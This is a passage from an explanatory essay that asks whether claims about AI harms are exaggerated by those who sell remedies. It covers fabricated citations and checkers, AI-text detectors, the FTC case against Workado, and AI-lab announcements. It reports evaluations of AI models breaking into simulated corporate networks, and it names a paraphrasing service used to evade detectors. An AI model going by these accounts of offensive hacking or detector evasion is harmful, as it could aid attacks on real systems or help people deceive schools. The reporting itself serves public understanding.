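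Suppose an archive receives 100,000 references a year. In 2021, 1,000 of them (1%) can't be matched, and in 2025, 1,400 (1.4%) can't. If ordinary errors are as common as before, they still account for 1,000, and the other 400 are new, which puts the archive's rate of hallucinated references at 0.4%.

Zhao and colleagues' estimates for August 2025 were as follows.

| Archive | Main subjects | Hallucinated share of references | Hallucinated references that month |
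|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | physics, mathematics, computing | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | social sciences, law | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | medicine, biology | 0.27% | 8,140 |

They estimated 146,932 hallucinated references for all of 2025, assuming the trend continued after August. Nearly two-thirds of the August total came from PubMed Central, where they examined only a tenth of recent papers.

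This method assumes that ordinary errors didn't become more common after 2022. The assumption is reasonable, because the rate rose in all four archives even though they cover different subjects and record references differently. In arXiv, the rate was also higher in fields where the wording of abstracts suggested more use of AI. Growth in paper mills could still explain part of the rise, particularly in medicine.

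Zhao and colleagues also used a stricter definition than GPTZero's. They counted only titles that don't seem to exist, so the faulty reference to MuSR would have passed as real. The harm was still substantial under the stricter definition, but the ransomware figure did not hold up when its definition was narrowed.

The outside checks show that the problem is growing, but their estimates of its size differ greatly. Zhao and colleagues' figures imply roughly 1,400 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in PubMed Central in August 2025. Topaz and colleagues, who studied the open-access part of the same archive, found about 51 per 10,000 at the end of that year. One likely reason for the lower figure is that Topaz's group left out references without PubMed identifiers, as Practical Neurology notes, and a made-up reference often won't have one. They also didn't estimate how many fakes their method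 missed.

### What the studies can't show about a single reference

In the hypothetical archive, nobody knows which 400 of the 1,400 unmatched references are the new ones. Accusing someone over each of the 1,400 would be wrong 1,000 times, a positive predictive value of 29%. Zhao and colleagues say that they estimate a total and do not classify individual references. Topaz and colleagues did classify them, with a positive predictive value of 91%, so about 360 of the 4,046 references they classified as fabricated may not be.

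Careful checking by hand can establish that a reference is false. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027), a paper for a February 2027 conference, started with 113,588 references from computing education papers published since 2021. It narrowed these down to 464 suspicious ones and confirmed only 30 as hallucinated, all in papers from 2025 and 2026. Of the 464, 225 had errors in the author list, most often a missing name, and another research team's classification would have labelled all 225 as hallucinations.

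Even a confirmed fake citation doesn't prove that the paper's author used a chatbot. Sakai and colleagues found a non-existent paper listed in Google Scholar, where an honest researcher could have copied the citation, so they oppose automatic penalties. Ansari traced one of GPTZero's 100 citations to an earlier preprint and suggested that a chatbot had learned it from there. But the preprint and the NeurIPS paper have nearly the same title, so the authors may have reused their own reference list.

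An author who didn't check that a source exists has still been careless. But applying GPTZero's definition requires judging how the error arose, and in borderline cases the citation alone isn't enough to tell.

### Why the seller's interest didn't settle the matter

Like a disease monger, GPTZero named a problem, described it as widespread and missed by experts, and offered a product to deal with it. The company's commercial interest was a good reason to look for an outside check, but it would have been wrong to dismiss the report on that basis, because outside checks supported its main claim.

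They also supported the claim that experts were missing the problem. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references to journal publication, and estimated that 85% of the hallucinated references remained in the published versions. When Topaz and colleagues did their audit, publishers had taken no action on over 98% of the affected papers.

This doesn't show that every conference needs to buy GPTZero's product, or how accurately such tools work. A journal might do as well by asking authors for a working link to each source.

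### Why this harm was easy to check

Anyone with an internet connection can search for a cited work to see whether it exists. GPTZero published its 100 examples, so authors could respond and readers could judge the borderline cases. The outside researchers didn't need the company's data or permission, because the papers were public.

They could also go back to papers from before chatbots. Nobody can do that for workslop, because BetterUp did not ask workers in 2021 how often colleagues sent them useless documents. For ransomware, much of the evidence about how criminals broke in belongs to the victims and the companies they hire to investigate.

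Fake references may become harder to count as they spread. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of non-existent works that Google Scholar lists because other papers cite them. Their method treats a title as real if several papers have cited it, so it will miss a fake that enough authors copy.

Chatbots can also cite a real paper for a claim that isn't in it. Hosseini considers inaccurate and biased citations a "bigger and more important problem" than invented ones, and told Retraction Watch that researchers are far from being able to detect them. If a company announced that 10% of papers misrepresent their sources because of AI, anyone checking the claim would have to read the sources and decide what counts as misrepresentation. The figure would depend on judgement, as counts of people with restless legs syndrome do.

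### Did the name "vibe citing" add anything?

Researchers were already studying the problem under other names. Experiments in 2023 measured how often ChatGPT invented references, and that year Denny and three colleagues warned a computing education conference that hallucinated references would start to appear in its field.

GPTZero tried several names. Its report on ICLR used "hallucitation". Shmatko and colleagues later rejected that word because it looks like a spelling mistake. They also rejected "hallucinated citations" as too long and "fake citations" as too much like a moral accusation. They chose "vibe citing" by analogy with "vibe coding", which means letting AI write software without checking it closely. Their headline still used "hallucinations".

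A name that doesn't accuse authors of fraud has some value, since many probably didn't know their references were fake, but "hallucinated citation" already attributes the error to the chatbot. The new name also groups invented works with garbled references to real ones, and the difference matters when a conference decides whether to reject a paper. The outside researchers mostly wrote about "hallucinated" or "fabricated" references. Sakai and colleagues, who had no product to sell, chose "HalluCitation", almost the same word GPTZero had used in its ICLR report, so a catchy name isn't much evidence of a commercial motive.

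## Do the products sold against AI harms work?

GPTZero was right that fake references were spreading, but that doesn't show that its Hallucination Check finds them reliably. A drug company has to show that a drug works before selling it. GSK, for example, had to test ropinirole against a placebo before American regulators approved it for restless legs. A company that claims to detect or prevent AI failures can generally start selling without any such evidence. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, can act against false claims only after a company has made them. Until it acts, buyers depend on the seller's own figures or on outside researchers.

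### Citation checkers

Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five research tools that look up references in scholarly databases. They manually checked 104 references from three documents and found 33 problematic and 71 sound. They did not test GPTZero's product.

The last two columns of the table extrapolate each tool's results to 10,000 references, 39 of them fabricated. Zhao and colleagues estimated this 0.39% rate for arXiv.

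| Tool | Problematic references caught (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) | True flags per 10,000 | False flags per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 38 | 5,050 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 37 | 4,770 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 34 | 3,930 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 28 | 7,440 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 21 | 2,810 |

RefChecker flagged 97% of the problematic references, but also 51% of the sound ones. In a set of 10,000 references with 39 fabricated, it would catch about 38 of the fabricated ones and wrongly flag about 5,050 others. Only one flag in 134 would be correct, a positive predictive value of 0.7%. HalluCiteChecker raised far fewer false alarms but missed nearly half of the problematic references, so its positive predictive value would be almost the same. HalRef flagged 75% of the sound references and 73% of the problematic ones, so its flags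 were no better than guesses in this test.

These projections are rough, because three documents are a tiny sample and 26 of the 33 problematic references came from one of them. Badalova and Mayr also counted a reference as problematic if it had an incorrect title, the wrong authors or a faulty identifier, whereas the 0.39% covers only works that don't seem to exist. Some of the 5,050 flags would therefore point to real mistakes, worth correcting but not evidence of fabrication. Still, fabricated references are so rare that even a much better tool would mostly flag sound ones. If RefChecker wrongly flagged only 10% of sound references, it would still raise about 1,000 false alarms to find 38 fakes.

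*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) reports a similar calculation for a larger test, in which most of the false references were artificial. The calculation assumes that 2% of references are false, five times the rate above. Even at that rate, only one in every six to ten flags from the best independent checkers, which were mostly general-purpose AI models, would be correct.

When Kim and colleagues let Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 look up references in databases, its false positive rate (the share of real references it flagged as fake) more than tripled, to 43%. The models tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found no match, but every database lacks some real papers. ICLR's checker made a related mistake when authors translated a foreign paper's title into English. Many models also flag real papers published after their training ended. The false positive rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.1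 rose from 41% to 76% on recent papers.

Kim and colleagues' own program did much better. It checked each reference first and passed only the uncertain ones to an AI model. The combination caught 99% of false references and wrongly flagged under 4% of genuine ones. If 0.39% of references were false, roughly one flag in ten would be correct. But Kim and colleagues developed the program alongside the test, so they treat this result as the best anyone could expect.

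### How good is GPTZero's checker?

Alex Cui, GPTZero's chief technology officer, told Fortune that Hallucination Check searches the web and academic databases for each citation and flags any that it can't find or can only partly match. According to Shmatko and colleagues, it catches 99 out of 100 flawed citations. They acknowledge that it wrongly flags sound citations more often than it misses flawed ones, but don't say how often.

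*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested GPTZero on references from real manuscripts and scholarly records. GPTZero caught 338 of 467 faulty references (72%) and wrongly flagged 1,358 of 2,889 correct ones (47%).

Shi and colleagues had built a rival checker, which scored highest in their own test. They also counted real papers with the wrong authors or conference as fake, whereas GPTZero is meant to ignore errors that a person could plausibly make. That could explain some of the fake references GPTZero missed, but not why it flagged so many correct ones. On a separate set that included tidy database records, GPTZero wrongly flagged only 17% of the correct references. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none in that set but 48% in the other. Results on clean data may therefore be a poor guide to how well a checker will work on real reference lists.

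Some tests don't measure false alarms. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes a test of another checker on the 100 citations that GPTZero had confirmed as hallucinated. The test contained no genuine references, so a tool that flagged everything would have scored perfectly.

### Detectors of AI-written text

Companies also sell software that estimates whether AI wrote a piece of text. Schools use it to look for cheating, and some journals and conferences use it to screen papers. The best detectors now very rarely flag text that a person wrote without AI.

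Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, tested Pangram's AI detector, a leading product, on 5,000 abstracts of scientific papers published before ChatGPT existed. It wrongly labelled one as AI-generated. If it did as well on student work, it would wrongly flag about 20 of every 100,000 essays written without AI, though the sample is too small to rule out a rate five times as high.

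Pangram was much less consistent at detecting AI-written text. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 AI models rewrite other abstracts from the same journal. Pangram missed 6.5% of the rewrites by OpenAI's GPT-5, but 80% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer.

To find out why, they trained their own detectors. One trained on Meta's earlier models caught over 99% of the rewrites by the last Meta model they tested before Muse-Glimmer, but only 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. Detectors failed most when a new model's choice of words differed most from that of its predecessors. Running a separate detector for each of the 23 models caught nearly all the rewrites, but the false alarms added up, and the combination flagged 12% of human-written abstracts. A school that buys a detector based on last year's test may therefore get one that misses text from this year's most popular chatbot. Within weeks, Pangram retired the version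 they had tested.

A detector's false positive rate also depends on what its user counts as AI writing. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) describes a test of GPTZero and Pangram on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT's release. Both rarely labelled these essays "AI". GPTZero also has a "mixed" label and reports how confident it is. When the researchers counted "mixed" essays as AI writing and accepted lower confidence, GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold. A school could make the same change without realising how many more students it would falsely accuse.

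### When a student uses AI to edit

Many students write their own essays and then ask a chatbot to improve the English. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) imitated this with 642 published abstracts. The AI detectors Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the originals from 2013–2015. After an AI model polished them, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. For abstracts from 2023–2025, the figures were 80% and 49%.

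Whether these are false positives depends on the school's rules. If the rules forbid all AI editing, the detectors were right. If the rules allow some, a student who followed them could easily be accused of cheating. Karr and colleagues think this could be especially unfair to people who use AI because English is not their first language.

Someone determined to cheat can avoid detection. Karr and colleagues ran the AI-written versions through Undetectable AI, a product that rewrites text to evade detectors. After that, Pangram and GPTZero each flagged no more than 4% of them. So a student who openly used a chatbot to polish an essay could be more likely to be flagged than one who had it write the whole essay and paid to disguise it.

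The experiment may exaggerate the risk from light editing, because Karr and colleagues told the model to improve the prose and make it sound more human, which allows much bigger changes than correcting grammar. NeurIPS (2026) reports a test in which Pangram flagged none of the kinds of editing the conference allowed, including proofreading and light copy-editing. That test used only ten passages, and the organisers had split the text into shorter pieces than Pangram normally uses. Both results could be right, because "editing" can mean anything from fixing commas to replacing every sentence.

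None of these studies counted how many students have faced false accusations. Karr and colleagues did not look at actual punishments, and results from abstracts may not apply to student essays. Nakajima and Mizuno cite earlier research in which detectors were more likely to wrongly flag writing by non-native English speakers, so the error rate could be higher for some students even if the average is low.

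### The case against Workado

Pangram and GPTZero are among the better detectors. Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold a much worse one. It advertised that its AI Content Detector could tell human writing from AI writing with 98.3% accuracy, and from September 2023 it charged $49 a month for unlimited use.

Workado had not built or tested the AI model behind the detector. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, students in Norway created the model for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado took its 98.3% figure from their results on academic text, but sold the detector mainly for marketing and other everyday writing. On everyday writing that mixed human and AI text, the students' best result was 74.5%. The model caught only 53.2%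 of the AI-written text.

An FTC press release mixed up these two figures. It gave 53% as the detector's accuracy on general-purpose content and quoted an official who said that the detector "did no better than a coin toss". But 53% is the share of AI-written text that the detector caught, not the share of all texts it classified correctly. If both figures come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the detector correctly classified about 96% of the human texts. It was still a poor product, with accuracy far below 98%.

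Workado also sold a tool for rewriting text that its AI detector flagged. It warned on its website that search engines and professors might penalise writing that a detector flagged, then added, "You can then use our paraphrasing tool to fix it!" It even boasted that its detector was so good that it would flag human writing that sounded "robotic". A false positive could therefore bring in a customer for the paraphrasing tool, much as an unreliable medical test could bring in customers for a company that also sold the pills.

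The FTC voted 3–0 in August 2025 to finalise an order against Workado. The company may keep selling its detector, but it must have reliable evidence for any claim about how well the detector works. It must also post a description of that evidence on its website within a day of making a claim, according to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025). The order binds only Workado, and it came too late for many customers, since the detector had been available from November 2022 and the advertisements in the complaint had stopped by June 2024.

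### Legal research tools

Some companies promise to prevent AI errors instead of detecting them. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters sell AI research tools to lawyers, who can get into serious trouble for citing a case a chatbot invented. The tools search a legal database first so that the AI model can base its answer on real documents. LexisNexis (2024) promised "hallucination-free linked legal citations".

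In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested these legal tools and found that they hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. GPT-4, OpenAI's general-purpose model, hallucinated more often. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, called the difference "a substantial improvement". A lawyer using GPT-4 would have been better off with one of the legal tools, as long as they still checked every answer.

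Both companies had grounds to object. LexisNexis's promise covered only linked citations, and an answer can link to a real case yet misstate what the court decided. LexisNexis's chief product officer told Law360 that the company's own analysis "suggests a much lower rate of hallucination". The objection on behalf of Thomson Reuters was that the researchers had tested the wrong product. LawNext (2024) pointed out that the researchers had quoted an executive's claim that searching a database cut hallucinations "to nearly zero", but he was talking about a Westlaw tool they had not tested. They then tested that tool, and it hallucinated about twice as often as the one they had tested first.

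The researchers first released their results in 2024. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises lawyers to read them with caution because they seem to describe older versions of the products. AI models have improved greatly since then, so the current tools may well make fewer mistakes, but the 2024 figures can't show how many fewer.

### Who pays for a false positive?

Schools and conferences buy AI detectors, but students and authors suffer when the detectors are wrong. Kim and colleagues describe a flag from a citation checker as "an accusation against a named author". Sellers have little reason to worry about false accusations unless their buyers do.

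In 2026, NeurIPS used Pangram to screen 969 position papers, which argue for a point of view. The conference allowed authors to use AI only for copy-editing and similar minor changes. The organisers rejected 178 papers without the usual right of appeal, and said they would reject another 123 unless their authors proved that they had followed the rule. They thought it "inappropriate for the research community as a whole to bear the cost" of sorting out borderline cases.

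The organisers had reason to trust Pangram. They had run it on 159 papers from a conference held before ChatGPT's release, and it never flagged half or more of a paper's text as AI-generated. They also set strict thresholds, usually rejecting a paper outright only if Pangram flagged at least 80% or 90% of its text. But the threshold was 50% for authors who had denied using AI or had not declared any use. An author who truthfully denied using AI could therefore have a paper rejected on weaker evidence than one who admitted using it. Given Pangram's record on human writing, this probably happened rarely, if at all, but those authors had no ordinary way to challenge the result.

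### Using an imperfect tool as a first screen

A tool with many false positives can still be useful if people check what it flags. If checking a reference by hand takes two minutes, checking all 10,000 in the earlier example would take 333 hours. Checking only the ones that RefChecker flagged would take about 170 hours and miss one of the 39 fakes. With HalluCiteChecker, the work would take about 94 hours but miss 18 fakes. RefChecker is therefore a reasonable choice for a journal that would otherwise check every reference, but a very bad one if the journal plans to reject every paper it flags.

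Badalova and Mayr recommend the tools only for this kind of preliminary screening. GPTZero gives similar advice about its own product, and its staff followed that advice when they confirmed the NeurIPS citations by hand. ICLR also checked by hand before rejecting papers for fake references.

This approach suits citation checkers better than text detectors. Anyone can settle a dispute about a reference by looking up the cited work, but rereading an essay won't reveal who wrote it. A school needs other evidence, such as drafts, a document's editing history, or a conversation in which the student explains the argument. NeurIPS asked for a version history from the authors it allowed to defend themselves. A student who wrote an essay in one sitting, or on paper, may not have a version history.

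ICLR avoided this problem when it screened its reviewers' reports. It ran two detectors on more than 75,000 reviews and told the organisers responsible for each paper which reviews both detectors had flagged as entirely AI-generated. The organisers treated a flag as one sign among others that a review might be poor. They could judge a review's quality by reading it, without knowing who had written it.

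A citation checker is safest when authors use it on their own papers before submitting them. They know which works they meant to cite, so they can dismiss a false alarm in a couple of minutes, and nobody is wrongly accused.

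## Are AI developers selling fear of their own models?

Unlike BetterUp and GPTZero, which warned people about problems with other companies' AI, Anthropic warned people about its own in April 2026. It said its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking for general release, and offered it to selected organisations so they could fix their software before criminals had anything similar. Two weeks later Sam Altman, chief executive of its rival OpenAI, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing".

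### What Anthropic claimed and what it sold

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting flaws in software. In a few weeks, the company's model Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another had gone unnoticed for 16 years in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

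Developers had already fixed both of these flaws. For many of the others, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint. Criminals can learn nothing from a hash, but when Anthropic later describes the flaw, anyone can check whether the description matches the hash.

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to Mythos Preview to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the free use ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens they sent to the model and $125 per million tokens it produced. A token is usually a word or part of one.

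Anthropic gave two reasons for restricting access to the model. It said other developers would soon have equally capable models and some might not handle them safely, so defenders needed to act first. It also said it lacked safeguards that could block the model's most dangerous output. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* points out that no regulator had forced Anthropic to hold the model back.

Anthropic said from the start that it eventually wanted customers to use such models widely. Nine weeks later, it released Fable 5 to the public. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 is the same underlying model as the new, restricted Mythos 5, but it passes risky requests to a weaker model. Fable 5 cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models.

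Anthropic also extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations, and since October security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access. The price has fallen by about two-thirds. The current version costs $8 and $40 per million tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

### Altman's bomb shelter

Altman made his accusation on a podcast, Core Memory's *The Great Reset At OpenAI* (2026). Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* quotes his parody of Anthropic's sales pitch, which begins "We have built a bomb". In the parody, the seller was about to drop the bomb on the customer's head and now offers a bomb shelter for $100 million, but only to customers it chooses.

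More seriously, he also argued that some people have long wanted to keep AI in the hands of a small group, and that fear is probably the most effective way to justify it. He conceded that some of the reasons for restricting AI this way are real and that "there are going to be legitimate safety concerns". So he was accusing Anthropic of exploiting legitimate concerns rather than inventing them.

The $100 million in the parody is the value of the free use that Anthropic had promised. But giving a product away can also win customers, which is why drug companies leave samples with doctors. Anthropic had already announced what it would charge once the free use ended.

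Altman had an obvious interest in the matter. According to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*, while the White House was negotiating over access to Mythos, OpenAI was offering governments a competing product, GPT-5.4-Cyber, and "capitalizing on the confusion". Nine days after the podcast came out, Altman announced that OpenAI would offer its next security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, only "to critical cyber defenders", as AIChief's *After dissing Anthropic for limiting Mythos, OpenAI restricts access to Cyber, too* reports. In August, OpenAI publicly warned about the hacking abilities its next model might have, and said it did so to be transparent.

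The two companies' policies differed. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reports that OpenAI also released a version of GPT-5.5 to everyone, with stricter limits on what it would do, while Anthropic at first offered the public no version of Mythos. Altman could fairly say that OpenAI was less exclusive. But once OpenAI was also vetting its customers, it was harder to believe that Anthropic's restrictions were only a sales trick.

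### Was the danger real?

The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models and doesn't sell any, had published its own results about a week before Neowin said that nobody could independently verify Anthropic's claims about the model's abilities.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In one, a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The other test, called The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, which the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's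 Opus 4.6.

These results confirm that Mythos Preview was a big advance, but they don't show that it could break into a typical company. The simulated network had weak defences and no security staff, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. Mythos Preview also failed a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment. A newer version had passed both by May, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

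The institute did not check the claim about thousands of flaws in real software, but there is some indirect evidence for it. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that software makers issued fixes at record rates over the summer. We would expect this if AI had started to find flaws in large numbers, though it doesn't show how many Mythos found.

Anthropic overestimated its lead when it predicted that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar abilities. Just over three weeks after the announcement, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). With so few attempts, the difference between GPT-5.5's two completions and Mythos' three could easily be luck. Anthropic's estimate made its product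 look more exceptional than it was, but it also understated the danger, because defenders had less time than Anthropic had led them to expect.

The AI Security Institute then spent five months building a much harder simulation, Zero Energy, with help from a security company. The simulation follows many of the practices that experts recommend, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. In December, the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had broken into the simulation without human help.

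| Model | Simulated network | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones (weak defences) | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones (weak defences) | 2 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy (stronger defences) | none |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy (stronger defences) | 11 of 11 completed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy (stronger defences) | 12 of 12 |

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the median cost of a successful attempt by the model was $168. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, said the institute had expected the simulation "to hold for a lot longer".

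The December test had weaknesses too. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the institute had switched off the safeguards that ordinary users face, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra separately, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) concludes that the model could pose a "meaningful risk to real-world systems" but did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

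These limits matter for OpenAI's own rating of both Astra models as "Critical" for hacking. One way for a model to reach that level is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. The institute said its results support the rating, but results from one simulated network don't show that the models can do this to many real systems.

Even so, the outside checks are evidence against the claim that Anthropic made the danger up. When researchers checked the popular figure for restless legs syndrome, they found a lower one, whereas harder tests of the latest AI models showed them to be more capable. The institute might gain attention and funding from alarming results, but it also published the failures of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol.

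### What criminals have done so far

A model that can break into a network in a test may not lead to more attacks. In September Martin reported that there had been no rise in attacks comparable to the record number of fixes. But by late November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The centre had no product to promote. It was describing incidents that organisations had reported, whereas the withdrawn ransomware paper had counted every attack by certain groups.

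But these attacks differed from the ones Anthropic had warned about in April. The NCSC said none of the weaknesses were new. Attackers were mostly combining freely available hacking software with cheap open models, or with access they had bought from illegal resellers. AI sped up their search for old mistakes, such as a password key somebody had forgotten about. The NCSC thought ordinary good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

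So for many organisations the best remedy at the moment is to install updates and control access, neither of which requires a model like Mythos. That could change quickly. After the December test, the NCSC published another warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which says that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

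### What Anthropic gained and lost

Anthropic stood to gain from the alarm whether or not the danger was real. It charges for access to Mythos and sells a security product, Claude Security, that now runs on the latest version. The April announcement was also good publicity for the models it would soon sell to everyone.

The institute's results also helped the sales case because Mythos Preview kept getting further into the simulated network as the testers let it use more tokens, up to their limit of 100 million per attempt. In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026), the writer Drew Breunig concludes that defenders must use more tokens to find flaws than attackers will use to exploit them. If he is right, customers can never stop buying tokens, because attackers will keep using them. At the original price, without discounts, 100 million tokens would cost between $2,500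 and $12,500, depending on how many of them the model produced.

Several of the organisations that endorsed the project also had something to sell. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were partners, and their cloud services offer Mythos Preview to participants. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security software. Praise from these companies is not an independent check on the model, although their engineers may well have been impressed by it.

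Fear of Mythos can't explain much of Anthropic's revenue growth in early 2026. Axios reported in April that the company's annualised revenue had risen from $9 billion to $30 billion since the end of 2025, but Mythos had only just appeared.

The alarm also cost Anthropic some business. The White House urged it not to give more organisations access, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Axios cites. In June the US government forced it to suspend Mythos 5. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) describes Anthropic as stuck under export controls, which barred it from letting foreign nationals use its models, while OpenAI released an update to GPT-5.5-Cyber. After two weeks, the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI also had to limit access, first releasing GPT-5.6 to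 only about 20 organisations at the government's request. The government might have imposed these controls even if Anthropic had said nothing, but a company that advertises its product as dangerous should expect officials to treat it as dangerous.

Mythos therefore differs from disease mongering in one important respect. Instead of seeking out customers who hardly needed the product, Anthropic turned most of them away and started with organisations whose software billions of people use, which plausibly needed it most. The resemblance could grow as Anthropic opens the programme to more buyers, if it persuades companies to pay for Mythos when they would be better off installing software updates.

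None of this answers Altman's complaint that fear helps a few companies keep control of AI, because even a real danger can give a company more power than it should have. The law firm Stephenson Harwood notes that the institute's job was to test what Mythos could do, not to judge Anthropic's motives.

### OpenAI's figures on distressed users

Outsiders could test Mythos because the institute had its own simulations and Anthropic gave it access. Checking what a developer says about its users' private conversations is much harder. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reported how many ChatGPT users showed signs of serious distress, and how much better a new version of GPT-5 responded to them.

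OpenAI defined three categories. The first covers signs of psychosis, in which people lose touch with reality, and mania, a state of extreme energy and excitement. The second covers suicide and self-harm. The third, emotional reliance, covers people who seem attached to ChatGPT at the expense of their relationships, obligations or well-being. OpenAI wrote a detailed guide to good and bad responses for each category. In the table, a response is "bad" if it did not fully comply with the guide or if clinicians judged it undesirable.

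| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users with possible signs, per million in a week | 700 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Messages with possible signs, per million | 100 | 500 | 300 |
| Fall in bad responses in real use | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| Fall in bad responses according to clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Bad responses in OpenAI's automated test, before and after | 73% → 8% | 23% → 9% | 50% → 3% |

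ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so a share of 1,500 per million would be 1.2 million people each week. The yearly number could be much higher, because different people may be in distress from one week to the next.

OpenAI warned that small changes in how it measures such rare events can have a large effect on the results. Suppose 500 in a million users have signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector finds 400 of them but wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else, or about 300 people. It would flag 700 people, 40% more than the true number, and about 300 of them wrongly. OpenAI explained this problem in a footnote and compared it to testing for a rare disease, but did not say how often its own detector was wrong.

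The improvements are also hard to interpret. OpenAI's headline figure, a reduction of 65–80%, is its own estimate from real conversations. The clinicians, who rated responses to difficult test conversations, found a reduction of 39–52%. The figures are compatible because the clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, while OpenAI compared it with the August version of GPT-5. Real conversations are arguably the better guide, but the larger figure depends more on OpenAI's own definitions and measurements.

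OpenAI gave only the relative change for real conversations. A 65% reduction could mean that bad responses fell from 20% to 7%, which would still be a serious problem, or from 1% to 0.35%, which would be a small one. Drug companies can mislead in the same way when they advertise that a pill halves a risk without saying how large the risk was.

OpenAI trained the new model to follow its guides and then judged success by whether the model followed them. This test shares a weakness with the prehypertension trial, which measured blood pressure and not heart attacks. To find out whether the new responses help, researchers would need to know what happened to the users, such as whether they contacted a doctor or a friend.

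The guides may still be good. More than 170 clinicians helped by writing model answers, rating responses or giving advice, and it is reasonable to think that a chatbot should not agree with a frightened user that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. But the clinicians who judged whether responses were desirable agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. A different group of clinicians might have produced noticeably different results.

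OpenAI's interest in these figures is almost the reverse of a disease monger's. It gains if people think that few users are affected and that the new model has largely dealt with the problem, and it does not sell a treatment for distress. A narrow definition would therefore suit it better than a wide one. There is no sign that OpenAI chose an especially narrow definition, since it counted "possible signs" and isolated delusions as well as full emergencies. But readers cannot tell whether a slightly different definition would have doubled the count.

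OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing any figures, because without them nobody outside the company could have made even a rough estimate. The figures are like a drug company's report on its own trial. They are useful until someone else repeats the work, but they don't replace independent testing. OpenAI again cited internal testing when it introduced a later feature that helps ChatGPT notice risks that emerge gradually over a conversation.

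### Does talk of extinction distract regulators?

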